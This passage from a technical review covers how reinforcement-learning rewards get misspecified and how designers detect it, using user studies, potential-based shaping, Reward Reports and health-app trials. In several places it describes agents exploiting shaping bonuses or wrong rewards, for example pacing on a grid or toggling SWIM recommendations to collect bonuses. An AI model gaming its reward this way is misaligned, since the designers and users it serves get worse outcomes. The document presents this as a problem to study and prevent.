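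The researchers also found, from what participants said during the sessions, that 83 per cent had weighed up how good each state was, as P25 did, while 30 per cent had mentioned that rewards accumulate or that it matters how often the agent visits a state. P23, one of the 30 per cent, said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, since the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. P23's reward still gives 0.5 in exactly that state; knowing that rewards accumulate does not tell a designer how large a reward is safe.

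Booth and colleagues conclude that neglecting how reward accumulates over time was the main cause of the wrong rewards. The analysis of the sessions supports this, but the counts alone do not prove it, because people who judged states one by one did not always write a wrong reward. Of the 30 participants, 25 judged states this way and 14 wrote valid rewards, so at least nine did both.

It is hard to say how often professionals make the same mistake. The study used one small gridworld, Hungry Thirsty, and its participants were a postdoctoral researcher, 17 doctoral students, five master's students and seven undergraduates. Some may have qualified as experts by passing a course. Professionals have more experience and more than an hour to work, but they seldom get a task whose rules fit on a page and whose objective is a single number. Of the first 12 participants, who worked on a six-by-six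 grid, four wrote a reward that worked in every layout, compared with 10 of the 18 who worked on a smaller grid. The groups are too small for a firm comparison, but the difference is consistent with harder tasks leading to more errors. Muslimani and colleagues later used Hungry Thirsty to test the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a measure of how well a reward's ordering of behaviour matches a person's.

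### Rewarding steps towards success

Of the participants, 97 per cent also used reward shaping, which means adding reward for behaviour thought to lead to success. P25's reward of 0.3 for not being thirsty is an example, because relieving thirst matters in this task only as a step towards eating. Shaping was unnecessary, since every available algorithm could learn from the unshaped reward.

If an agent receives a reward only when it completes a long task, it may act at random for a very long time before it receives anything to learn from. Metzger and colleagues point to a 2020 finding that a reward function modelled too closely on reality may slow learning. In a live system, the agent's experiments affect real users while it learns, so the developer has a strong incentive to add hints to the reward, even if they make it less accurate.

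When a designer adds rewards as hints, an agent can collect them without ever finishing the task. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give the example of an agent that should reach a goal on a grid as quickly as possible. The designer gives it 1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step. From five steps away, walking straight to the goal earns 5 and ends the task. Stepping away and back again earns 1 every two steps indefinitely, which comes to 6 after twelve steps, so the agent's best policy is never to reach the goal. A reward of −1 for every step until the goal avoids this problem, because the return is then the negative of the number of steps taken.

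The same thing could happen in SWIM. Suppose a developer wants the agent to fix slow pages sooner and adds a bonus whenever latency falls. The agent can switch recommendations off to lower latency and earn the bonus, then switch them back on and repeat. This increases its total reward if the bonus exceeds the penalties for the two changes plus any other reward lost during the cycle. Each bonus rewards a real improvement in latency, but the agent caused the slowness.

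### Shaping that leaves the best behaviour unchanged

The loop disappears if the agent has to pay back the bonus when it undoes its progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which can be any estimate of how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the ordinary reward plus

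$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

To find the effect on the return, add up the extra rewards along a trajectory. The first two are

$$\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\right] + \gamma\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\right]$$

The two terms with $\Phi(s_1)$ cancel, and so does the potential of every later state except the last. This is called a telescoping sum:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^{T+1}\,\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_0)$$

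If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, $\gamma^{T+1}$ shrinks to zero and the first term vanishes. If the task ends, the designer can make the term vanish by giving the final state a potential of zero. The extra rewards then add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Every trajectory from the same starting state gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Shaping also lowers each $Q(s,a)$ by $\Phi(s)$, the same amount for every action in that state, so the action with the highest value stays the same.

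In Knox's grid, the designer could set the potential to minus the distance from the goal. Without discounting, a step towards the goal would then add 1 to the reward and a step away would subtract 1, so the agent would gain nothing by pacing back and forth. In Hungry Thirsty, the designer could set the potential to 1 in states without thirst and 0 in states with it. The agent would receive a bonus when it relieved its thirst and lose the same amount when thirst returned. Under P25's reward, the agent instead receives 0.3 at every step without thirst, which gives it a reason to stay at the water.

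Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the reward, any shaping that is not potential-based makes a worse policy look best in some environment, so a designer who knows nothing further about the environment cannot be sure that it preserves the best policy. They traced several well-known faults in shaped rewards to bonuses that were not potential-based. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends their result by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve optimal policies. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner proposed shaping in 1938 to build up complex behaviour in animals, and Porteus established a result similar to the 1999 one in 1975.

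Even a change as simple as adding the same constant to every reward can do harm that a designer would not expect. Knox points out that this is safe only if all trajectories from a given state have the same length. In the grid with −1 per step until the goal, adding 2 to every reward would make each step worth +1, so the agent would do best by never reaching the goal. In Hungry Thirsty, which always lasts 200 steps, adding a constant does not change which behavior is best.

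The guarantee for potential-based shaping also depends on the designer using the same discount factor as the agent, because otherwise the added rewards don't cancel out. Knox adds that people often overlook two of the theorem's assumptions, one of which is that the agent stores its values in a table. An agent with a neural network only approximates the values, so shaping may change the policy it learns even if the best policy stays the same. The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. The ideal potential would be the value of each state under the best policy, but a designer who knew those values would have little need for a learning system. Ng, Harada and Russell found that potentials based on distance or subgoals greatly reduced learning time, but a misleading potential can send the agent in the wrong direction for a while.

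Few designers seem to use the safe form of shaping. Knox reports a review of 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, 13 of which used shaping to reward behaviour such as staying near the centre of the lane or keeping further away from other vehicles. The reviewers examined eight of the 13 in detail. None of the eight kept the shaping rewards apart from the true reward or used a recognised safe method, and only two acknowledged using shaping. Knox advises writing a reward for the outcome first and keeping any shaping in a separate function, so that the developer can plot both returns during training. If the shaped return rises while the true return stays flat, the agent is earning shaping rewards without improving the outcome.

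In SWIM's reward, the penalty of 0.1 for changing the configuration serves two purposes. It accounts for a real drawback of each change, and it discourages constant switching, as a hint about how a good policy behaves. Someone who later wants to correct the penalty cannot tell how much of the 0.1 serves each purpose.

### Trial and error

Designers usually settle on a reward by trying one, looking at the result and adjusting. In a separate survey, Booth and colleagues questioned 24 practitioners from two companies' AI research divisions and two universities, all of whom had designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two of them (92 per cent) had used trial and error on their most recent one. Ten had started by specifying a performance objective, fewer than had started from intuition about how the agent would learn (15), someone else's reward function (15) or knowledge of how the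 agent should behave (13). The survey allowed several answers, and it predates the common use of language models to write reward code.

Eighteen of the 24 practitioners had judged their rewards by watching the agent after training had finished, and seven said they had found the agent exploiting a loophole and had closed it. A system that keeps learning during operation has no finished agent to watch, and each trial affects its users. Scoring example trajectories does not require a trained agent, but only two practitioners had done it.

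Even when trial and error produces a good result, it may produce one that works only with the algorithm and settings the designer happened to use. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but fails on new data. Let $M$ be the agent's true performance, $D_1$ the training set-up in which the designer tried the rewards, and $D$ a wider range of set-ups. A reward $r_1$ is overfitted to $D_1$ if there is another reward $r_2$ such that

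$$\mathbb{E}_{D_1}[M \mid r_1] > \mathbb{E}_{D_1}[M \mid r_2] \quad \text{but} \quad \mathbb{E}_{D}[M \mid r_1] < \mathbb{E}_{D}[M \mid r_2]$$

An overfitted reward need not be misspecified. It may rank all behaviour correctly and still be hard for another algorithm to learn from.

To measure the effect, the researchers generated 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, excluding obviously wrong ones. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates action values, and ranked the rewards by the total time the agents spent without hunger during training. They repeated the process with other discount factors and another learning rate, which sets how far each new experience moves the estimates. They also trained agents on 107 rewards that the experts had written, using Q-learning and three deep learning algorithms (PPO, A2C and DDQN).

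The table gives the agreement between rankings as Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

| Set-ups compared | Rewards | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
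| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

Ignoring ties, a $\tau$ of 0.07 means that the two set-ups rank a pair of rewards in the same order about 54 per cent of the time, when chance alone would give 50 per cent. The differences for single rewards were large. One reward gave 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 for everything else. In 1,000 further runs, agents given this reward went without hunger for about 47 of every 200 steps with a discount factor of 0.8, but for only about 6 with 0.99.

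The correlations probably overstate how much of this is overfitting. The best policy can depend on the discount factor, so some of the 5,196 rewards may have been right at one discount factor and wrong at another. Random differences between training runs also push the correlations towards zero. The comparison of algorithms partly avoids the first problem, since all 107 rewards encoded the task at least in the easy layouts, but with so few rewards, most of its correlations are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

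With a discount factor of 0.99, the best of the 5,196 rewards gave −0.05 for every hungry step and 0.5 for every other step. This is the plain reward multiplied by 0.55 and lowered by 0.05, a change that doesn't affect how behaviours rank in a task of fixed length. In the repeat runs with discount factors of 0.8 and 0.5, it did at least as well as the rewards that had originally come first there. It fell well behind the best reward only at the higher learning rate. Among the experts' 107 rewards, the plain reward itself came first with both PPO and A2C. So in this task, where agents can learn without hints, the reward closest to the objective also transferred well to most other set-ups.

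Many of the experts tried a better reward during their session than the one they submitted. The researchers took the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts, and retrained agents on all their rewards with standard versions of PPO, A2C and DDQN. For 15 of the 22, an earlier reward clearly beat the submitted one with at least one of the three algorithms. DDQN agents trained on an earlier reward from participant P20 averaged about 28 steps without hunger per run, while those trained on P20's submitted reward averaged 0.2. The submitted reward used numbers as large as 100, whereas the earlier one stayed between −0.1 and 1.

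This test used a broad definition of overfitting. An earlier reward had to beat the submitted one by only 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 runs, an average of four steps per 200-step run, and could do so with any of three algorithms. The researchers also did not use the algorithm settings the participant had chosen, with which the submitted reward may have worked well. The result is still a warning for developers of live systems, who may replace the learning algorithm but keep the reward.

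Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting that helps a particular algorithm learn. Knox makes the same distinction for the discount factor, whose effect is easy to misjudge. In a self-driving car that makes ten decisions a second, a discount factor of 0.99 gives an event 69 seconds in the future a thousandth of the weight of an immediate one.

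### Wrong beliefs about the system

The participants in the Hungry Thirsty study knew all the rules, so their mistakes were in working out what a reward would lead to. A developer can also misjudge a reward by reasoning correctly from wrong beliefs about the system. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) builds a theory of reward misspecification around this possibility. It starts from what the person expects the agent to do and treats the reward as their attempt to produce that behavior.

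In a simple example, an agent can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor wants the agent to end up safe but mistakes the unsafe switch for the safe one, and so writes a reward that favours it. The agent maximises this reward correctly and ends up in the unsafe state. Showing the supervisor the reward again would not help, because it is correct given what the supervisor believes.

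The theory describes a designer's expectations using $x^{\pi}(s)$, the discounted number of times a policy $\pi$ visits state $s$. The designer expects $x^{\pi}(s) = 0$ for a state the agent must avoid and $x^{\pi}(s) > 0$ for a goal. They choose a reward that would produce the expected behaviour if the system worked as they believe. The reward is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal in the real system violates an expectation. This test is narrower than comparing the order of all trajectories, because mistakes in ranking suboptimal policies don't count.

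A designer may be wrong about what the agent can do or what its actions cause, about which policy it will choose, or about whether that policy meets the expectations. P25 was wrong about which policy the agent would choose. Misjudging whether a policy meets the expectations is likely when chance is involved, as when the designer must judge how often an agent will cross nine squares without becoming thirsty.

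Mechergui and Sreedharan use the switches to prove that in some cases no reward both looks right to the person and works in the real system. They conclude that it can be a mistake to search for the person's one "true" reward. The proof depends on the example attaching each reward to an action in a state. The agent cannot act after reaching an end state, so the supervisor can reward only the pressing of a switch. If the supervisor could reward arrival in the safe state, the same reward would work whichever switch led there. This is another reason to reward outcomes instead of the steps towards them, but doing so does not remove the problem, because people also leave out penalties for events they believe impossible. A SWIM developer who thinks that shutting down a server never interrupts a visitor's request will not write a penalty for interrupted requests.

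The uncertainty that leads developers to choose online learning also affects the reward they write. The agent can learn from experience that shutting down a server interrupts requests, but it cannot learn from its reward that people object to the interruptions.

As a remedy, Mechergui and Sreedharan propose inferring a person's expectations from the reward they wrote. Their program uses a model of the person's beliefs to identify possible goals, which are states that every optimal policy would visit in that model, and possibly forbidden states, which no optimal policy would visit. It does not assume that high-reward states are goals, because people often put hints into their rewards. It then looks for a policy in the real system that visits all the possible goals and avoids all the possibly forbidden states. If no such policy exists, it asks the person about the states that prevent one.

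The tests used five types of gridworld, with grids of up to 12 by 12 squares. The program needed an average of 1 to 15 questions, depending on the task, and less than five minutes. A simplified version of an existing method called inverse reward design, which asks no questions, broke an average of about one to six expectations. The comparison used simulated people who always answered correctly, and the program received their beliefs about the grid as input. For a live service, someone would first have to find out what the developer believes about the service.

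The program also assumes that the reward would produce the right behaviour if the person's beliefs were true. P25's reward does not meet this condition. P25 knew how the grid worked, so the program would find that the best policy in both models stays at the water and never visits the food. It would list the food among the states that may be forbidden, find no conflict and let the agent drink forever without asking any questions. Mechergui and Sreedharan describe an extension for people who plan imperfectly, which considers good policies as well as optimal ones, but they report no tests of it.

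## How a wrong reward shows itself in operation

An agent's score rises even when its reward is wrong, so the first sign of trouble tends to come from a measure outside the reward, such as sales or complaints, or from an engineer who notices odd behavior.

### From the code to the complaint

SWIM's revenue term also counts requests that the site never answers. Suppose 100 requests arrive at each step, and each answered request earns the owner 0.015 with recommendations and 0.010 without. Without recommendations, the site answers all 100 in an average of 1 second. Recommendations overload it, so it answers only 60 and takes 5 seconds. The owner then earns 0.9 per step instead of 1.0, so the recommendations reduce revenue and annoy visitors.

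The reward function calculates a revenue of 1.5 with recommendations on. After weighting, the extra revenue adds 1.0 to the reward, while the slower pages subtract 0.8. An agent that tries switching recommendations on therefore receives 0.2 more per step. It raises its estimate of that action's value and soon switches recommendations on whenever traffic reaches this level. Its average reward climbs and then settles, which looks like successful learning.

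Sales fall and visitors complain. An engineer may wonder why the site spends computing power on recommendations while it fails to answer 40 per cent of its requests. These symptoms show that something is wrong, but they don't identify the reward as the cause, because an agent that had learned badly from a correct reward could produce them too.

When an agent behaves badly, a developer needs both the return and some measure outside the reward to tell whether the agent failed to maximise its reward or succeeded in maximising a wrong one. Researchers often report only one of these. Of the eight self-driving papers with shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues examined in detail, only three reported the return. Most compared trained agents by other measures, such as collisions, which can't distinguish the two causes on their own. In one of the eight papers, Jaritz and colleagues did trace their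 simulated racing cars' failure to take the best path around the track partly to the reward, which encouraged the cars to stay in the centre.

Measures outside the reward also show trade-offs that a single score hides. *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (2026) describes an agent that chooses doses for patients in early drug trials. When its reward included a penalty for toxicity, the agent exposed fewer patients to toxic effects but led to the correct dose less often. Without the penalty, it led to the correct dose about as often as standard trial designs, but more patients suffered toxic effects. Either agent's reward could rise over time, so a doctor would need to see toxicity and dose accuracy separately.

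### What live operation adds

Users of a live service get worse results when the reward is wrong and when the agent experiments. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes the Decision Service, a Microsoft system that ordered news stories on the MSN homepage for tens of millions of users. It uses a contextual bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning that chooses an action to suit the current situation and considers only the immediate reward, here a click. To collect data, it picked a story at random for a third of its decisions on MSN.

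A click is only a proxy for a reader's interest, so the MSN team also tracked measures that were not part of the reward. In a two-week test on one segment of the page, clicks were more than 25 per cent higher than with the editors' ordering. Visits per user and the average length of a visit held steady or rose. If they had fallen, the team would have had reason to doubt the reward.

Random choices make odd behaviour harder to interpret, because a strange action may be a deliberate experiment. Some services experiment even more. HeartSteps, an app that encourages physical activity, did nothing but explore during its first trial. According to Gazi and colleagues, its second trial probably gave up some short-term reward to collect data that would be more useful later.

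A policy can also perform worse because conditions change while the system runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained a policy on one day of MSN data and tested it on data from the next two days. It achieved 73 per cent of the click rate of a freshly trained policy on the second day and 46 per cent on the third. Users can mistake the effects of drift for a reward error, but drift usually lowers the reward the agent receives, whereas behaviour that a wrong reward encourages does not.

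Rewards also arrive late. If readers click on sensational headlines quickly and on other stories more slowly, a system that learns from each click as it arrives will favour the sensational ones for a while. The Decision Service waits for the same period after every decision, ten minutes on MSN, and then records a reward of zero if nobody has clicked. This removes the advantage of fast clicks, but a click after the deadline still earns no reward.

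The agent also influences the data it later learns from. If it never shows sports stories to a group of readers, it gets no evidence that they would click on them, however long it runs. Random choices fill this gap, provided the system records how likely each choice was. It can then estimate the average reward of a different policy $\pi$ from $N$ past decisions:

$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{\mathbf{1}[\pi(x_t)=a_t]\; r_t}{p_t}$$

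Here $x_t$ is the situation, $a_t$ the action taken, $r_t$ the reward and $p_t$ the system's probability of choosing that action. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ keeps only the decisions where $\pi$ would have chosen the same action. Dividing by $p_t$ compensates for rarely chosen actions, so a story that the system had a one-in-thirty chance of showing counts thirty times.

The estimate goes wrong if the log does. MSN's editors sometimes lock a breaking story in place, overriding the program. Suppose there are ten stories, and the log pairs the editors' story with the probability of the story the program had picked. The editors' story was certain to appear, so a click on it should count once. Instead it counts $1/p_a$ times, where $a$ is the program's pick, and on average this comes to

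$$\sum_{a=1}^{10} p_a \cdot \frac{1}{p_a} = 10$$

Agarwal and colleagues planted this and other faults in a day of MSN data. They trained a policy on the faulty data, then estimated its performance on both the faulty data and correct data. Without a fault, the two estimates were within 5 per cent of each other.

| Fault planted in the training data | Factor by which the estimates differed |
|---|---|
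| Clicks on the two most popular stories arrive early | 1.3 |
| Overridden choices logged with the wrong probability (10 per cent of decisions) | 3.0 |
| Input data reveal which story the system chose | 8.7 |
| Browsing history reset to default values (20 per cent of the data) | 1.2 |
| Readers' demographic data missing | 2.4 |

The factors come from simulated faults, although Agarwal and colleagues had encountered all but the first in practice. None of these faults is an error in the reward formula but, like such an error, they can produce a good score with disappointing results.

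One fault they describe did occur in the live service. An MSN model was performing poorly, and the team found the cause by replaying its recorded run exactly. They had started it from a model trained on too narrow a range of data, which triggered a bug in the learning software. The bug reset the range of allowed predictions so that it no longer fitted the actual rewards of −1 and 0. The reward was correct, and adjusting it would have made matters worse.

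### Exo-feedback and Reward Reports

A deployed system can also change the world around it. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) calls this exogenous feedback, or exo-feedback, and uses a thermostat to distinguish it from two simpler loops. In control feedback, the thermostat follows a fixed rule, such as turning on the furnace when the room gets cold. In behavioural feedback, a smart thermostat changes its rule based on how well it has kept the temperature. Exo-feedback can arise if many homes install smart thermostats, because people may come to expect a different level of comfort and a whole town's electricity demand may shift. In the paper's other main example, a video service recommends whatever keeps people watching, and creators respond by making videos full of outrage and conspiracy theories.

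Exo-feedback can make a wrong reward look better. On a slow SWIM site, impatient visitors leave and don't return. The lighter traffic makes the site faster, so the satisfaction term rises even though the least satisfied visitors are gone. The agent then learns only from visitors who tolerate delays. Retraining on recent data would not help, because that data also excludes the visitors who left.

As a remedy, *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document called a Reward Report, which developers keep updating for as long as the system runs. Its six sections cover the system's basic details, what the system optimises and why, its relation to institutions and affected people, and its implementation, evaluation and maintenance. The table shows how a few entries might look for SWIM.

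| Entry in the Reward Report | Example for SWIM |
|---|---|
| Performance metrics (in the reward) | Average latency, arriving requests, servers in use |
| Oversight metrics (outside the reward) | Share of requests answered, latency of the slowest 5 per cent, sales, returning visitors |
| Known failure modes | Keeping recommendations on during an overload |
| Measurement details | Whether failed requests count towards average latency |
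| Update triggers | More than 1 per cent of requests unanswered for ten minutes |
| Changelog | Date of and reason for each change to a weight |

The oversight metrics are the most useful entry in a reward report for detecting a wrong reward. Developers must list what they will monitor besides the reward and explain why it is not part of the reward. They also set update triggers, which commit them to reviewing the system when one of these measures crosses a threshold. Gilbert and colleagues illustrate the format with reports on several systems, including a film recommender and a traffic controller, but do not test whether developers who write such reports find errors sooner. A report can't help with a side effect that nobody thought to list, unless it prompts someone to ask the people affected.

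### Comparing two returns

Once someone has noticed bad behaviour, the developer can test whether the reward function is at fault. Andrew Ng, in *Machine Learning Yearning*, calls this the Optimization Verification test. His example is a program that learns to land a helicopter with its engine off but flies worse than a human pilot. The developer computes the reward for both flights, and if the human's flight does not score higher, the reward function is at fault.

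A live service seldom has an expert's performance to compare with. Knox and colleagues suggest changing the observed trajectory just enough to remove the undesirable behaviour. For a system that learns in operation, the diagnosis then goes as follows:

1. Retrieve the observed trajectory with its raw measurements, and check that the odd action was not a random experiment.
2. Recompute the rewards from those measurements using the written formula. If they differ from the rewards the agent received, the fault is in the code or the logging.
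3. Ask people who know the service to describe a better trajectory that starts from the same state and changes as little as possible.
4. Compute the return of both trajectories with the agent's discount factor.
5. If the worse trajectory has the higher return, or the two are equal, the reward is wrong. If the better one has the higher return, suspect the learning algorithm, missing information in the state, or drift.

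In the SWIM example, the agent turns recommendations on as traffic grows, although the owner would have preferred them off. Both cases use the same number of servers, so server cost can be left out of the comparison.

| | Observed: switched on | Preferred: left off |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, weighted by 4 | −2.8 | −2.0 |
| Revenue, weighted by 2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Reward per step | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Penalty for the change (once) | −0.3 | 0.0 |
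| Return over ten steps, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 1.0 | 0.0 |

With this discount factor, ten equal rewards add up to $(1-0.9^{10})/0.1 \approx 6.51$ times a single one, so the observed return is $0.2 \times 6.51 - 0.3 \approx 1.0$. The worse trajectory scores higher, so the reward is wrong. Revenue is the only row in the table that favours the observed behaviour, so that is where to look for the error. If the formula counted only answered requests, weighted revenue with recommendations on would be 1.8, and the observed return would fall to about −6.8.

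Now suppose a request with recommendations is worth only 0.012. The weighted revenue as written is then 2.4, the reward per step is −0.4, and the observed return is about −2.9. The preferred trajectory scores higher, so an agent that still switches recommendations on has not learned its task. It may have had too little experience of heavy traffic. Its state may not include the rate of arriving requests, so that busy and quiet periods look the same. Or the site may have handled this traffic well until a recent update made recommendations slower. Such drift would leave the action value out of date, and more experience should correct it.

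### Where the comparison misleads

The test can miss an error in the reward function. In the second version of the example, the revenue term still counts unanswered requests, but at the lower price this error is too small to reverse the order of the two trajectories. Even if the test indicates a fault in the learning algorithm, the reward function may also be wrong, and a better algorithm may find a trajectory where the error does matter. With more capable learners, this can happen abruptly, as it did at the highway merge.

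The developer has to compare the two trajectories over a long enough period. In the first version, the observed trajectory earns 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 in its first step, less than the preferred one, so a developer who compared only that step would wrongly blame the learning algorithm. A developer can make a similar mistake with the discount factor. If the preferred trajectory wins only when the developer uses a higher discount factor than the agent does, the agent's behavior is consistent with its own discount factor, and that setting is what needs to change.

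Chance can decide a comparison between single trajectories. If an agent takes a sensible risk and is unlucky, the alternative trajectory scores higher even though the agent's policy is better on average. The developer then has to compare expected returns over many similar situations. The preferred trajectory must also be one the agent could have chosen. An engineer who knew about tomorrow's advertising campaign might have added servers tonight, but an agent without that information could not have learned to do so.

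The hardest part is usually working out what would have happened in the preferred trajectory. SWIM can simulate it. A live service can estimate it from its log if the service sometimes made the preferred choice at random and recorded the probability of making it. Agarwal and colleagues' formula covers only immediate rewards, so it can't account for harm that appears many steps later.

If actions are not chosen at random, the comparison may credit an action with a difference that existed before it was taken. Doctors, for example, choose treatments partly according to how ill a patient is. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) tested learning algorithms on records of stroke patients from a registry of 129,000. Apparent improvements in treatment appeared mostly under rewards that did not correct for such differences between patients, and shrank after correction. The study used past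 records and did not affect any patient's treatment, but a developer who compares returns from an ordinary service log faces the same problem.

### Faults in deployed health apps

Some of the most detailed accounts of online learning in service come from clinical trials of phone apps, whose researchers have to document what the software did. Oralytics encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. Twice a day, its algorithm decides whether to send a prompt. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, define brushing quality as

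$$Q = \min(B - P,\ 180)$$

where $B$ is the brushing time in seconds and $P$ the time spent pressing too hard. The reward is $R = Q - C$. The cost $C$ applies only when the app sends a prompt to someone who has recently had many, with a lower threshold for people who already brush well. It represents the risk that people will start to ignore prompts, which a bandit algorithm would otherwise not consider. The team tuned the size of the cost in simulations and judged the results by $Q$, so a badly chosen cost could not hide behind a high $R$.

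Judging the algorithm by $Q$ does not expose an error in $Q$. Dentists recommend brushing for 120 seconds, but $Q$ keeps rising until 180 seconds. A prompt that gets one person to brush for 170 seconds instead of 120 therefore adds as much reward as a prompt that gets another to brush for 60 seconds instead of 10. A dentist would probably prefer the second. If the algorithm concentrated on people who already brush enough, the average of $Q$ would still rise. Breaking the results down by participant would help reveal this, and the team's later analysis reported brushing quality at the lower quartile as well as the average.

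*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists the faults that affected the algorithm in the main trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 participants, each for 70 days. The algorithm went down twice, for two days each time, affecting 23 and then 24 participants. It failed to read from its database three times, affecting seven participants in all, and twice it could not get one participant's app data for several days. Separately, the system saved the data of seven participants incorrectly, and the researchers had to leave them out of their analysis.

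Participants still received prompts during the breakdowns because each phone stored a schedule for the full 70 days. If the algorithm could not make a new schedule, the system sent each prompt with a 50% probability. It also kept faulty data out of the learning process.

*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes a fault that automatic checks missed. Staff looking at a dashboard noticed that only a small fraction of participants had any prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working, but another program had stopped waiting for its output too soon and sent out blank schedules. The team also saved all the raw sensor data behind each reward, which would let them recompute the rewards later.

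A second trial in 2024 tested MiWaves, an app to help young adults use less cannabis, with 122 participants. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) reports that on the first day the staff removed some fraudulent participants, but nobody updated the algorithm's list to match, so some people received treatment meant for someone else. The developers fixed the problem within a day.

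None of these incidents was an error in the reward formula, and the monitoring would probably not have caught one. It checked for missing data, crashes and an unreasonable number of prompts. If the cost $C$ had been set too low, Oralytics would have sent more prompts than people wanted, but the number could have stayed within the permitted range. The planned ADAPT trial on physical activity will keep similar records of delays, updates and fallbacks, according to *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026).

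The Oralytics data also show that apparent learning can be due to chance. During the trial, the algorithm's estimate of the benefit of a prompt rose steadily for mornings when the participant had brushed poorly and received frequent prompts over the previous week and had not opened the app the day before. Trella and colleagues then simulated the trial 500 times with prompts that had no effect in that situation, and the estimate behaved much the same. For evenings after poor brushing and few prompts, the rise was greater than chance would explain. A developer investigating an odd decision should rule out chance before changing the reward.

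In another trial, the researchers used a reward that they expected to become wrong over time. The LowSalt4Life 2 app can send people with high blood pressure a reminder when they arrive at a grocery store or restaurant. The team wanted people to choose food with less salt but could not measure this on the spot. Instead, the reward is 1 if the person opens the app within 30 minutes and 0 if not (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025, *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*). This is a reasonable substitute early on, because people who are not used to looking for low-salt food need the app to find it. If the programme works, some will later choose low-salt food without opening the app. The algorithm would then receive 0 for a success and might send fewer reminders than it should.

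Gonzalez and colleagues accepted this because too many reminders are a burden, and they plan to check after the trial how well the stand-in worked. The error would be slow to appear, because the algorithm updates its policy only two and four months after a person joins. The team expected two to four visits to a store or restaurant a week, so each person would provide only about 17 to 35 rewards before the first update.

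## Explaining decisions by splitting the reward into parts

Comparing the returns of two trajectories can show that a reward function ranks a bad trajectory above a better one, but only after someone has noticed the bad behaviour and described an alternative. A developer may also want to know which part of the reward led the agent to a particular decision. Reward decomposition can show this by keeping the parts of the reward separate while the agent learns.

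### What a log leaves out

A monitoring log contains the state, action and reward of every step, but not the returns that the agent expected from the other actions, although its choice depended on them. Metzger and colleagues illustrate the problem with the cliff walk, a standard exercise in which an agent has to cross a grid without falling off a cliff. If the agent keeps its action values in a table, anyone can look up a square beside the cliff and see that stepping over the edge has a low value. Someone inspecting a neural network that holds the same knowledge sees only a long list of numbers, each of which can affect the values in many squares.

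The logged rewards aren't enough to explain an action, because the reward that explains it often comes later. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that learning passes a delayed reward back to the states and actions that led to it, so an important action may earn no immediate reward. Adding a server in SWIM is an example. A trained agent also doesn't keep a plan that a developer could retrieve.

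The same behaviour can also have opposite causes. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a paper on teaching reinforcement learning, describes an agent that receives a reward for ending in a pit. Calculating the best policy exactly shows that the pit is the right choice only if this reward is above 7.774. With a reward of 20, the agent learned to head for the pit in all ten training runs, which is correct under that reward. With a reward of 5, an agent that had not learned well enough did the same, although a better policy existed. During the research for the paper, this second case was at first mistaken for reward hacking. The exact calculation settled the question, but it requires a complete description of the environment, which nobody has for a live service.

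An action's value explains little if it is a single number. In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, Erwig, Fern and colleagues train an agent to collect fruit on a grid where lightning strikes at random. In one state, moving right has the highest value, but you can't tell from that value whether the reason is a particular fruit on the right or a higher chance of lightning elsewhere.

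### One action value for each channel

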